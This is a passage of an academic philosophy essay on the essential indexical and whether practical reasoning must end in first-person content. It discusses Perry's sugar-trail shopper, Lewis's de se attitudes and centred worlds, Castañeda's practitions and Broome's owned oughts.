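# The essential indexical and the first-person content of practical conclusions

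## First-person thoughts and practical conclusions

An indexical is a word such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Many philosophers hold that a few indexicals are essential, meaning that no name or description of the same person, time or place can serve the same purpose. The claim goes back to papers by Hector-Neri Castañeda in the 1960s and by John Perry and David Lewis in the late 1970s, which dealt mainly with belief.

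The claim also bears on practical reasoning, by which people settle what to do. Someone can know which action would achieve a goal, and who should do it, without realising that he is that person. This raises the question whether practical reasoning must end in a first-person thought about what *I* am to do, or whether it can end in a thought with no "I" in it, or simply in an action. If it ends in an action, there is a further question whether only a first-person thought describes that action correctly.

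### The shopper with the torn sack

The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry says he once followed a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor, pushing his cart around a tall counter in search of the shopper with the torn sack, to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, but he never caught up. Finally he realized that he was the shopper he was trying to catch. He stopped following the trail and rearranged the torn sack in his own cart.

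Perry believed from the outset that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right. He later came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and this new belief seems to explain why he stopped.

A small addition turns this into a case about practical reasoning. Suppose that on his third circuit Perry reasons that the sugar is coming from a torn sack, that setting the sack upright would stop it, and that people ought to stop a mess they are making when they easily can. He concludes that the shopper with the torn sack ought to set it upright. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it picks out both the right act and the right person. But Perry keeps going round the counter with the sack still leaking in front of him. He describes a very similar case himself, in which he imagines thinking that the person making the mess should say so, and sees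 no reason to suppose that he would then stop his cart.

The unaware shopper has first-person thoughts, just not about the sack. He is walking briskly round a counter, presumably because he has concluded that he himself should catch the culprit. He is also not weak-willed. A weak-willed shopper thinks "I ought to right this sack" but walks on because he can't be bothered, so he fails to do what he thinks he ought to do. The unaware shopper could honestly say that he was doing everything he thought he ought to do.

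### Believing something of oneself as oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indexicals* illustrates the idea with two speakers. When John and Mary both utter "I am hungry", John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is. "I" has one fixed meaning, unlike an ambiguous word such as "bank", which has several. The philosopher David Kaplan called this fixed meaning the word's character. It is roughly the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and it gives the word a different content for each speaker. The reference of "that" or "he" also depends on a pointing gesture or on what or whom the speaker has in mind. Any shopper in the store could have uttered Perry's sentence "I am making a mess", but if only Perry's sack was torn, only he would have said something true.

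The supermarket case depends on the distinction between *de re* and *de se* beliefs. A belief is *de re* ("of the thing") when it is about a particular person or object and a report of it may use any name or description of that person or object. In Perry's example, Patrick believes that the dean is wise. The dean is Frank's neighbour, but Patrick does not know Frank. In some circumstances one may still report that Patrick believes Frank's neighbour to be wise, because the report is about the man, whatever Patrick calls him. A belief is *de se* ("of oneself", Lewis's term) when it is about the thinker as himself, and he would express it with "I".

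A person can have a de re belief about himself without having the corresponding de se belief. To show this, Perry adds mirrors at both ends of the counter. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, takes it for the messy shopper going up the other aisle, points, and says "he is making a mess". What he says is true, and his belief is about himself. But the belief would make him speed up, and the shopper he was trying to catch would speed up too.

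The mirror case also shows that "indexical" and "first-personal" are different notions. "He", said while pointing, is indexical but not first-personal. An impersonal thought, such as "the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess", contains no indexical, setting aside the present tense, which some theorists also treat as indexical. Before his discovery, Perry could have had any number of thoughts about the messy shopper, some impersonal and some indexical, and still have lacked the thought that stopped him.

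Philosophers sometimes compare this gap in his knowledge to a map without a "you are here" arrow. The comparison helps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* adds a caution that applies to the shopper, whose trouble is not with space or time. He may know which aisle he is in and what time it is, but he has not worked out which of the people in the shop he is.

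English reports of another person's thoughts tend to obscure the distinction. "The shopper believes that he is making a mess" has two readings. On the first, it is true during the chase, because he believes this of the person who is in fact himself. On the second, it becomes true only at the end. Castañeda introduced a pronoun for the second reading, written "he\*" or "she\*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Consciousness* (2017) replaces it with the more natural "he himself" or "she herself", and applies it to Oedipus. Early in Sophocles' play, Oedipus believes, of the man who is in fact himself, that a prophecy had marked him out to kill his father. He believes only later that he himself is that man.

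The device identifies a thought as first-personal without settling what the thought contains, and Castañeda changed his mind on that point. Orilia and Rapaport recount in *Thought, Language, and Ontology* that he first held that the words after "that" in "Tom believes that he himself is happy" express the same proposition Tom expresses by saying "I am happy". After corresponding with Robert Merrihew Adams, he came to think that they only depict Tom's thought, as closely as another speaker can.

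Reports of practical reasoning are ambiguous in the same way. "The shopper concluded that he ought to right the sack" might describe him on his third circuit, before he realizes the sack is his, or just after he has looked down into his cart. If the report says "he himself ought to", it can only describe him after he has looked.

The phrase "essential indexical" has had more than one use. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explains that Castañeda applied it to "I" and "now" because no other expressions define them, while he himself used it for cases where an indexical conveys information that another way of referring to the same thing would not. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon, then glances at her watch and dashes off, saying that it starts *now*. Both sentences refer to the same time, but only the one with "now" explains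 to Fred why she is running. Perry complains that readers took him to mean that Jane needed some inner counterpart of the word "now" to have the belief that moved her, which he denies having claimed. So an indexical may be essential to explaining an action to a bystander, but it is a further question what thoughts the agent must have had, and the dispute over practical conclusions is about those thoughts.

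### What practical reasoning might end in

The traditional model of practical reasoning is Aristotle's practical syllogism, which combines a general premise about what is to be done with a particular premise about the situation. In an example from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the premises are that everything sweet must be tasted and that this thing is sweet, and someone who is able and unhindered must then act on them at once. A supermarket version would run: whoever has a leaking sack ought to set it upright; I have a leaking sack; so… Philosophers disagree about what belongs after the "so", and there are five candidates in this case.

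| Candidate | What it is | First-personal on its face? |
|---|---|---|
| "Righting the sack would stop the mess" | a belief about means | No. It mentions no agent at all. |
| "That shopper ought to right it" | an ought-belief about someone | No. "That" is an indexical, but not the first-person one. |
| "I ought to right it" | an ought-belief about oneself | Yes. |
| The intention to right it | a state of mind directed at acting | Unclear. "I shall right it" contains "I"; "to right it" does not. |
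| The act of righting it | something the shopper does | No. An act has no wording, though a first-person thought may be part of doing it intentionally. |

John Brunero's *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* surveys views about what that conclusion is. Present-day defenders of the Aristotelian Thesis, the view that the conclusion is an action, include Christine Korsgaard, Jonathan Dancy and Sergio Tenenbaum. John Broome and Sarah Paul hold that it is an intention. Joseph Raz and Robert Audi hold that it is a belief with normative content, such as the belief that one has conclusive reason to do something. Brunero allows both intentions and normative beliefs. He denies that merely discovering the means to an end is practical reasoning, a point he credits to Bernard Williams among others. This denial counts against the first row of the table.

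"Conclusion" here means the proper end of a line of reasoning, as opposed to the place where it happens to stop. An emergency in the next aisle may interrupt the shopper's thinking without concluding it. The main arguments use cases in which something goes wrong late, and these are easily adapted to the shopper. Imagine that he has discovered the truth and intends to right the sack, when sudden paralysis stops his arm. His reasoning looks complete and faultless, so critics of the Aristotelian Thesis infer that it ended with the intention. Raz replies that the same argument would place the conclusion even earlier. A weak-willed shopper who judges that he ought to right the sack, but forms no intention to, has also finished his reasoning and lacks only resolve. Brunero answers that some reasoning leads directly to an intention, as when someone intends an end, sees that only one means will achieve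 it, and forms the intention to take that means. If a distraction prevents him from forming it, his reasoning is unfinished. In *The Conclusion of Practical Reason* (2007), Tenenbaum argues that intention is not a tenable stopping place and defends a version of the Aristotelian Thesis.

The unaware shopper, who concludes only that "the shopper with the torn sack ought to set it upright", is harder to classify. An Aristotelian can say that his reasoning is theoretical, though about a practical subject. Defenders of the thesis say the same of any reasoning about how someone ought to act that does not result in action. If subject matter makes reasoning practical, as Raz holds, the classification is less clear, because what another person ought to do is also a practical subject.

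The dispute over whether practical reasoning concludes in a belief, an intention or an action leaves open whether the conclusion must be first-personal. Two philosophers could agree that the shopper's reasoning ends in an intention and still disagree about its content. One might say that he intends that he himself right the sack, and the other that he simply intends *to right the sack*, with no mention of anyone. Castañeda's proposal that intentions have a special kind of content, which he called practitions, belongs to this dispute about content.

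### Three questions that the case runs together

When Perry finally looks into his cart, he gains a new premise ("I am that shopper"), he is in a position to draw a new conclusion ("I ought to right it"), and he stops merely knowing how the mess could end and ends it. Because all this happens in one moment, it is easy to treat three questions as one:

1. Must the premises include a first-person belief?
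2. Must the conclusion have first-person content?
3. Is first-person content what separates practical reasoning from theoretical reasoning about means?

Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. On this view, the shopper must believe that he himself has the leaking sack, because otherwise he would never look in his own cart, but his reasoning then ends in the bare intention to right the sack, or in the act of grasping it. The reverse combination is also possible. A passer-by sees an abandoned cart with sugar pouring from it, reflects that the mess ought to stop and that anyone nearby could stop it, and decides "I'll do it". Here "I" seems to appear only in the last step. An opponent will argue, on the first question, that he must have relied on the belief that he himself was nearby.

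The first question is also narrower than it may look, because people reason from more than beliefs. Brunero's simple example of reasoning from ends to means begins with an intention, "I shall E", adds the belief that I shall E only if I do M, and ends with "I shall M". The "I" is already present in the initial intention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, the target of critics of the essential indexical is the claim that explaining or rationalising an action requires indexical thoughts, which may be "beliefs, desires, or intentions". A first-person thought of any of these kinds would satisfy that claim, so someone can accept it without taking a side on whether the thought must be a belief in the premises or an intention at the end.

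Answering yes to the other two questions would not answer the third, which requires a criterion for distinguishing practical from theoretical reasoning. "I am making a mess" is a fully first-personal thought, but Perry could have reached it by ordinary detective work, without asking himself what to do. Anyone who proposes first-person content as that criterion has to explain why this thought is a conclusion of theoretical reasoning.

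One common way of distinguishing practical from theoretical reasoning gives the first person a large role. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Practical Reason* describes it, theoretical reasoning treats facts in impersonal terms open to anyone, while practical reasoning proceeds from the point of view of the person in the predicament. The same entry calls a rival account arguably better. On that account, theoretical reasoning is also first-personal, since it is the reasoning of someone making up their own mind about what to believe, and the two kinds of reasoning differ in whether norms for belief or norms for action govern them.

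Elizabeth Anscombe, who did much to revive the practical syllogism in the twentieth century, had a different complaint. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) opens by quoting her remark that people commonly suppose practical reasoning is ordinary reasoning that leads to a conclusion such as "I ought to do such-and-such". If this is a mistake, a shopper could reach "I ought to right the sack" by ordinary reasoning, and something other than the "I" in that conclusion would have to make reasoning practical.

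## Perry and Lewis: action needs beliefs about who and where one is

Perry and Lewis each published a paper in 1979 about what people believe when they have first-person thoughts. Both philosophers test accounts of belief by asking whether they explain what people do, and both find that the traditional account does not. This makes their papers important to the study of practical reasoning, although neither paper contains a theory of it.

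### Replacing "I" with a name

When Perry stops his cart, he can explain why by saying "I came to believe that I am making a mess". Perry then tries referring to himself in another way. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" sounds nearly as good, but only because the listener assumes that Perry knows his own name. A man who had forgotten his name could believe the same thing and keep pushing the cart. To complete the explanation, Perry has to add "and I believe that I am John Perry", which uses the indexical again.

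A wrong name works equally well. If Perry had said "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess", he would have explained nothing. If he then added "and I believe that I am de Gaulle", his stopping would make sense again, although he is not de Gaulle and de Gaulle has spilled no sugar. The explanation depends on who Perry takes himself to be. In outline, the argument runs:

1. "I came to believe that I am making a mess" explains why Perry stopped.
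2. For any name or description *a* of Perry, "I came to believe that *a* is making a mess" explains it only if Perry also believed that he was *a*.
3. Perry would express that further belief with "I".
4. So a report of his beliefs that uses no indexical does not explain why he stopped.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Perry supports it by trying candidates for *a* and showing that each one fails, which is persuasive but not a general proof.

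The same thing happens with times and places. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and leaves because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. He had believed all along that it starts at noon, so that belief helps explain why he moved when he did only if he also came to believe that it was now noon.

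In Perry's example, a hiker is lost in a wilderness for which he wrote the guidebook. He is standing beside Gilmore Lake, looking at the Mt. Tallac trail, and he knows that the best way out from Gilmore Lake is up the Mt. Tallac trail. He stays where he is because he thinks he might be at either of two other lakes. He sets off when he comes to believe that *this* is the Mt. Tallac trail and *that* is Gilmore Lake.

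These are all self-locating beliefs, which Perry calls "locating beliefs". Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could mark exactly the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are. Perry thinks it plausible that "I" and "now" can replace the other indexicals, so that "that is Gilmore Lake" might amount to "what I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake". He sees no way, though, of replacing either "I" or "now" with the other.

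### The search for the missing belief

If Perry acquired a new belief, it should be possible to say what he now believes. On the traditional view, which he calls the doctrine of propositions, a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition. Propositions are true or false absolutely, not true for one person and false for another. Two propositions about the same things are different if they contain different concepts. The sentence "I am making a mess" does not identify such a proposition, because another shopper could have used it to say something false. A defender of the doctrine has to supply a concept that fits Perry and nobody else.

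The concept need not be the same on every occasion. In the supermarket, Perry may have been thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He objects that his belief that this philosopher was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. He adds that the concept might not fit him, because he might have forgotten that he had shaved that morning and gone to the A & P instead. Then the proposition about the bearded philosopher would be false, while his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

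A more private concept would avoid the second objection. The logician Gottlob Frege held that each person is aware of himself in a "special and primitive way" in which nobody else is aware of him. María de Ponte, in *Demystifying the Myth*, follows Perry's later work in distinguishing two readings of this claim. The first, which is harmless, is that everyone is presented to himself in the same special way, much as everyone scratches his own back in the same way. The second is that each person has a way of his own that nobody else can share, so that only he can grasp some of his thoughts.

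The second reading leads to what Perry calls propositions of limited accessibility. Only Perry could express the proposition he expressed by saying "I am making a mess", and the professor's proposition about the meeting would become inaccessible after noon. Perry admits he has no conclusive argument against such propositions. He rejects them because he believes in a single common world, without a private perspective for each person, and thinks his examples give him no reason to abandon that belief.

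Another suggestion is that Perry acquired a de re belief about himself. Some philosophers analyse de re belief as belief involving a concept that fits its object, and some add that the concept must be especially vivid or secure. These analyses make matters worse, since Perry may have had no fitting concept of himself. If de re belief requires no concept, the mirror case is a problem, because there Perry has the de re belief but speeds up instead of stopping.

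One could instead treat propositions as true or false only relative to a person and a time, but this would not solve the problem. "I am making a mess" would then express something true for Perry at that moment and false for the other shoppers. But anyone may believe that it is true for Perry at that moment, including people who have no reason to check their own carts. The same problem arises when the believer is the person for whom it is true. The professor might write "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard and believe for hours that the sentence will be true for him at noon, but when noon comes he still needs to realize that it is noon.

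### What someone believes and the state of believing it

Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the belief state he is in when he believes it. Shoppers who notice sugar on the floor and are ready to say "I am making a mess" all share a belief state. Given normal desires, that state leads each of them to look in his own cart. But what they believe differs, because each shopper's belief is about a different person.

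Conversely, people can believe the same thing by being in different states. Perry believes of John Perry that he is making a mess, and a shop assistant watching him may believe this too. Perry's position is privileged because only he can believe it by being in the state that goes with "I am making a mess", even though the proposition itself is not private to him.

To keep believing the same thing as time passes, a person has to change belief states. Before noon the professor is in the state that goes with "the meeting will begin", then in the one for "the meeting is beginning", and later in the one for "the meeting has begun". Throughout, he believes of noon that it is when the meeting begins. The three states call for different actions, which Perry lists as preparation, movement and apology. When Rip Van Winkle wakes after sleeping for twenty years, his belief states have not changed, so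 he has a new set of mostly false beliefs, including that he is a young man.

Perry uses sentences with indexicals to classify these states, but he stressed in discussing Jane and her meeting that the states need not contain anything like an indexical. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) extends the point to thought and action in general. His example is a newborn that sees a nipple in front of it and sucks. Any other infant in the same perceptual state would do the same, and each would feed itself. Perry calls such states and movements efficient because the same design serves different creatures in different places, and he sees no need for an inner "I" to make it work.

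The same paper describes a soldier, Elwood Fritchey, who has lost his memory and cannot find himself on a list of names. When a nurse brings food, he knows who is hungry and whose mouth the food should go into. Perry calls this primitive self-knowledge. It comes from ways of learning that normally inform a person about himself, such as feeling hungry, and it guides actions that normally affect the person who performs them. Elwood does not link this knowledge to what he reads about "Elwood Fritchey".

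De Ponte quotes Perry's 2019 book to the same effect. Perry says there that indexicals play an essential role in explaining action in particular cases, and that the real explanation comes from the distinction between what someone believes and how he believes it. The 1979 paper is compatible with this, but he writes there that locating beliefs "seem essentially indexical", so it is easy to see why readers took him to be making the stronger claim.

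### Two gods and one world

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, rejects Perry's division of labour and changes the account of what people believe. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, those in which it is true. Believing that glue dissolves in acetone is then taking the actual world to be one of those in which it does. Lewis argues that some knowledge cannot be of this kind.

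Lewis imagines two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new proposition, because he already knew them all.

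Lewis concludes that the objects of belief are properties, which believers ascribe to themselves. The god who finds out where he lives ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Ordinary beliefs about the world work the same way, so to believe that glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. All belief is therefore de se, and belief in a proposition is the special case in which either everyone in a given world has the property or no one does.

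Someone might reply that there is a proposition the gods don't know. There could be a second world, qualitatively identical to the first, in which the gods have swapped places, and perhaps neither god knows which of these worlds is actual. Philosophers who accept that qualitatively identical worlds can differ in this way believe in haecceities, non-qualitative features that make each individual the one it is. Schwarz describes a view on which each of us knows a priori which haecceity is our own, so anyone who knew where every haecceity was would have to know who they were.

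Lewis answers that a god might know that he is in the first world and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on. He would know the proposition he expresses by saying "I am on the tallest mountain" without knowing that his words express it. The disagreement then depends on whether a thinker automatically knows which haecceity is his. If he does, the believer in haecceities can answer Lewis, but only by assuming that every thinker has something that looks very like the self-locating knowledge in dispute.

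### Centred worlds

An equivalent version of the theory uses centred worlds, an idea Lewis takes from W. V. Quine. Quine's example is a cat that wants to be on a roof and away from a dog. In a world with many similar cats, some safe and some not, the cat wants to be one of the safe ones, which is more than wanting that world to be actual.

In the notation common today, a centred world is a triple ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩, where *w* is a possible world, *i* is an individual in it and *t* is a time at which *i* exists there. Lewis himself pairs a world with one of its inhabitants, and handles time by letting the inhabitant be a momentary slice of a person. For any property *F*, the corresponding content is

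*C*<sub>F</sub> = {⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩ : *i* has *F* at *t* in *w*}.

Someone who self-ascribes *F* has a true belief if the triple of his world, himself and the present time belongs to *C*<sub>F</sub>. The content is an ordinary proposition if membership in *C*<sub>F</sub> depends only on the world. The two gods know that their world is *w*, but neither knows whether his centre, leaving out the time, is ⟨*w*, the god on the tallest mountain⟩ or ⟨*w*, the god on the coldest mountain⟩. Both centres have the same world, so no set of worlds can distinguish them.

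The theory explains the mirror case. Before his discovery, Perry self-ascribes the property of watching a man who is making a mess, and afterwards he self-ascribes the property of making one. Both beliefs are about him, but only the second gives him a reason to look in his own cart.

Lewis thinks that Perry's theory works as well as his own but is needlessly complicated. They differ over a madman called Heimson, who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Perry holds that Heimson and Hume are in the same belief state but believe different things, one false and one true. Lewis holds that they believe the same thing, since both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, though only Hume has it. He wants what people believe to explain their behaviour, so he wants it to depend only on what is in their heads. Perry's theory gives a simple account of agreement. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist,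 both believe of Heimson that he is Hume. Lewis has to explain this agreement through the psychiatrist's beliefs about himself, such as the belief that he is treating a patient who is Hume.

### What each theory says about decisions

Lewis extends his account to desire. The two gods might like their world and want no other without caring which god they are. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a further desire, but not a desire for another proposition to be true. Because Lewis treats both belief and desire as de se, he can adapt decision theory by assigning probabilities and values to centred worlds instead of worlds, leaving the rest of the theory unchanged.

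He illustrates this with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Perry had imagined lost in the Stanford library. Lingens has learned from his reading that there are two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford and one in Harvard's Widener Library, and that he is one of them. The man at Stanford must go down to get out, and the man at Widener must go up. Lingens wants to get out himself.

| What the two men do | If Lingens is at Stanford | If Lingens is at Widener |
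|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad |
| Stanford man goes up, Widener man goes down | Bad | Bad |
| Stanford man goes down, Widener man goes up | Good | Good |
| Both go up | Bad | Good |

Each row is one kind of world. In the first and last rows, the outcome is good for one man and bad for the other, so to evaluate his options Lingens has to consider both which world would result and which man in it he might be.

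Neither Perry nor Lewis gives an account of what someone decides when he decides to right a sack of sugar, but each theory suggests one. Suppose two shoppers with torn sacks each decide to right their own. On Perry's approach they are in the same state, and each would say "I'll right it", but they decide different things. One decides that John Perry will right his sack, which a shop assistant could also hope. The first-person element is in the state of deciding. Perry's later work supports this extension by applying the same distinction to bodily movements. Two people who reach for their drinks in the same way bring about different results.

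On Lewis's approach, both shoppers decide the same thing, to have the property of righting the sack in one's cart. That property does not involve any particular person. "I shall right it" and "to right it" therefore express the same decision, which is first-personal because the shopper takes the property as one for himself to have. This assumes that the theory covers intentions. Lewis argues that it covers belief, desire, and attitudes that consist at least partly of them. If an intention is a separate kind of state, applying the theory to it requires a further argument.

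If practical reasoning ends in a decision, Perry can say that the content of the shopper's decision is an ordinary proposition about John Perry, though the shopper's mental state is first-personal. Lewis makes the content itself first-personal, but without including a word or concept for "I" in it.

### Two robots

Lingens has a first-person desire, to get out himself, as well as a first-person uncertainty. The following example, which comes from neither Perry nor Lewis, removes the first-person desire. Two robots, A and B, each control a wheel, and both have the goal of making the total outcome as good as possible. Turning A's wheel adds 10 to the total, turning B's subtracts 6, and leaving either wheel alone adds nothing. Both robots know these effects. Each chooses independently, so its choice is no evidence about what the other will do.

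Suppose that one of the robots gives probability *p* to being A, and therefore 1 − *p* to being B. For this robot, the expected value of turning its wheel is

10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 6.

This is greater than zero, the value of not turning, only when *p* is greater than 3/8. If the robot thinks there is a one in four chance that it is A, turning is worth −2 and it should not turn. If it thinks the chances are even, turning is worth 2 and it should turn. The right choice differs between the two cases even though the impersonal information is the same.

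The robot would also benefit from finding out which one it is. If it is equally likely to be A or B, a robot that first learned its identity would turn only if it were A, for an average of 5. Without that knowledge it can expect only 2. The information is therefore worth 3, even though it rules out no possible world.

The result depends on the robots choosing independently. If they were copies bound to make the same choice, either both would turn or neither would. Both turning is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot should turn, whatever probability it gives to being A.

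### The step from some actions to all

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perry's cases have convinced many philosophers that some belief states cannot be described in non-indexical terms. Critics such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dispute this claim. Even if it is true, it does not follow that every action needs a self-locating belief.

In each case, ignorance or error about who he is, where he is or what time it is keeps the agent from acting well. It doesn't follow that everyone who acts well has a correct belief on the matter. A driver who thinks a bridge has collapsed will not cross it, but drivers who do cross may never have considered whether it was standing. Similarly, the professor's ignorance of the time may keep him in his chair even if some people get up from chairs without any belief about the time.

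Changing the robots' payoffs illustrates the same point. Suppose turning is worth 10 if A does it and 6 if B does it. The expected value is now 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 6, which is positive for every *p*, so the robot should turn its wheel and needs no opinion about whether it is A or B.

The robot may still have to think of the option as turning *its own* wheel. That would be a first-person element in what it chooses, not a belief about which robot it is. The calculation doesn't settle whether this element is needed, because it assigns a value to "turning" on the assumption that a robot which settles on turning will move its own wheel.

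## Castañeda and Broome: concluding what I am to do

Castañeda thought that acting intentionally requires thinking of the act as one's own to do. He held that what an agent decides has a special kind of first-person content, which differs from the content of any belief, including a belief about who or where the agent is. The philosopher John Broome places the first-person content earlier, in the belief that leads to the intention.

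### Contents of the form "X to do A"

Castañeda set out his theory in *Thinking and Doing* (1975), where he uses "intention" to mean what a person intends rather than the state of intending it. He argues that an intention is a practition, a content of the form "X to do A", and not an action or a proposition.

Perry might have three different thoughts at his cart. "I am righting the sack" describes what he is doing, and "I will right the sack" predicts what he will do. Both are true or false. The third, "I to right the sack", neither describes nor predicts. English has no ordinary sentence for it, although the infinitive in "I have decided to right the sack" comes close. Robert Good explains in *The Question of Conation in Action Theory* that the "to" stands for what Castañeda called the practical copula, which connects subject and predicate in an "actional" way instead of a contemplative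 one.

Predictions and intentions can each occur without the other. A man who knows his habits may be sure that he will oversleep tomorrow without intending to, and he may intend to get up at six while doubting that he will.

In Castañeda's theory, as Bratman (1999) describes it in *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action*, believing and intending are the same attitude, endorsement, with different contents. To believe that it will rain is to endorse the proposition that it will rain, and to intend to run is to endorse "I to run".

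Practitions about oneself as oneself are intentions. All others are prescriptions, such as "you to right the sack". An order, a request and a piece of advice may share this prescription and differ only in how the speaker puts it forward. Intentions have to be first-personal because a person can settle only his own actions by making up his mind. He can tell, ask or advise other people to do things, but they must then decide whether to do them.

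### Reasoning with practitions

An argument is normally valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The practition "I to right the sack" is neither true nor false, so Castañeda needs a substitute for truth. He gives practitions two values, Legitimate and Nonlegitimate. Roughly, a practition is Legitimate if the act fits the ends that matter in the situation, given the facts. Intentions and prescriptions have much the same kind of Legitimacy and exactly parallel logics. A valid inference then preserves the good value, which is truth for propositions and Legitimacy for practitions.

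A single inference can mix the two kinds of content:

1. If my sack is leaking, I to right it.
2. My sack is leaking.
3. So, I to right it.

The first premise combines a proposition with a practition, and the result is a practition. It is Nonlegitimate in only one case.

| My sack is leaking | I to right it | If my sack is leaking, I to right it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| True | Nonlegitimate | Nonlegitimate |
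| False | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| False | Nonlegitimate | Legitimate |

The inference is valid because the top row is the only one in which both premises have the good value, and the conclusion has it there too. "I will right it" does not follow from the same premises, since Perry may wander off without righting it.

The unaware shopper can reason just as well from "if the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess, that shopper to right it". He concludes "that shopper to right it", which is practical but prescribes an action for someone he hopes to catch. To conclude "I to right it", he also needs the premise "I am that shopper". So in this case Castañeda's theory requires both a self-locating belief as a premise and a first-person conclusion.

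Castañeda had a reason for believing in practitions that has nothing to do with the first person. He held that "ought" turns a practition into a proposition, so that "I ought to right it" is true or false although "I to right it" is not. This helps with a puzzle in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Suppose Ann ought to bandage a man whom she will rob next week. If she bandages a man whom she will rob, it follows that she will rob someone. On the common principle that whatever follows from what ought to be so also ought to be so, Ann ought to rob someone. Castañeda can answer that the "ought" applies only to "Ann to bandage him", and not to the proposition that she will rob him. Orilia and Rapaport, who studied under Castañeda, say that the theory of practitions gives a simple solution to all the paradoxes of this kind. As his former students they may be generous, but the Ann case does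 show why someone might want practitions.

### Why "you to do it" does not move the speaker

A shop assistant who tells Perry to right his sack endorses the practition "you to right it", but she does not right it herself. Endorsing practical content is therefore not enough to make a person act. First-person content is not enough either, because Perry can endorse the prediction "I will right it" and go on standing there. Only content that is both practical and first-person leads directly to action.

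| | About the thinker as himself | About someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | "I will right it": a prediction | "He will right it": a prediction |
| Practition | "I to right it": an intention | "He to right it": a prescription |

So Castañeda cannot say that thinking is practical only if it has first-person content, since commands and advice are practical too. He can say that first-person content distinguishes the conclusions a thinker can carry out from those he can only pass on. But why should endorsing a practition move the thinker to act only when its subject is "I"?

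The philosopher Myles Brand raised a related objection. A person in a room where he could jump and touch the ceiling may focus on himself doing so and still not jump. Brand concluded that intending must include something that pushes the agent to act, and that Castañeda had left it out. In reply, Good says that Castañeda distinguishes having the thought "I to jump" from endorsing it. Focusing on oneself and on jumping produces the thought, and endorsing it sets off the movement unless something interferes. By contrast, a person can endorse the proposition "I will jump" without jumping.

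This answers Brand's charge that the theory contains nothing except focusing, but it does not explain how the shopper differs from the assistant, who also endorses a practition. The best explanation available to Castañeda seems to be that "X to right it" calls for an act by X. If the assistant thinks of X as someone else, she has to get X to do it, for instance by speaking. If she thinks of X as herself, she has nobody to tell, and her endorsement can guide her own movements. The unaware shopper shows that *being* X is not enough, since the practition he endorses about the messy shopper only keeps him going round the counter.

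A critic can grant all this and still ask whether the word "I", or anything corresponding to it, explains how a thought leads to action. Perhaps some thoughts lead to action because they are directly connected to the thinker's own body, whatever their content. Castañeda identifies which thoughts have that connection in people, but he doesn't prove that no other thought could. He continued to work on the problem until the end of his life. *Indexical Reference and bodily causal diagrams in intentional action* (1992), which he completed months before his death, deals with the practical syllogism and the immediate cause of action.

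### Oughts that belong to someone

Broome's stated aim in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), as Southwood notes in *The Motivation Question*, is to explain how believing that you ought to do something causes you to intend to do it. Broome first has to say which sense of "ought" he means.

Broome, in *Williams on ought*, compares "Alison ought to get a sun hat" with "Alex ought to get a severe punishment". The sentences have the same grammar, but getting the hat is up to Alison, and she is at fault if she doesn't get one, while Alex is not at fault if he escapes punishment. Broome says that Alison *owns* the first ought but Alex does not own the second. He admits that "owned" is a metaphor, and that responsibility and fault only roughly capture it. He means a normative relation, so Alison owns the ought even if she doesn't care about the sun.

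Ordinary English has no way of making the owner explicit, so Broome invents one. He writes "Alison ought that Alison gets a sun hat" for the owned ought, and "it ought to be the case that Alex gets a severe punishment" for the other. In symbols, with *p* for a proposition, the two forms are

O<sub>A</sub>(*p*) and O(*p*),

where the subscript names the owner.

Ownership can affect what people should do. Broome reports a late lecture in which Bernard Williams discussed the rule that everyone must refrain from lying. The rule requires each person not to lie, rather than giving everyone a shared project of reducing the total amount of lying, which might sometimes call for a lie. Williams made a similar point about Hector, who thinks that he must confront Achilles. Hector's reasons are his own and do not amount to a general requirement that someone bring the confrontation about.

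Ownership also shows that a first-person ought-belief may fail to lead to action for a reason unrelated to identity. Suppose Alex knows who he is and believes "I ought to get a severe punishment". He may rationally do nothing about it, because he takes the punishment to be somebody else's responsibility.

### The owner who does not know it

Broome's central principle is Enkrasia, which in rough form tells people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Broome (2015), in *Replies*, gives the full version from his book. Rationality requires of a person that, if at some time she

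1. believes that she herself ought that *p*,
2. believes that *p* would come about as a result of her own intention, if she intended it, and
3. believes that *p* would fail to come about as a result of her not intending it, if she did not,

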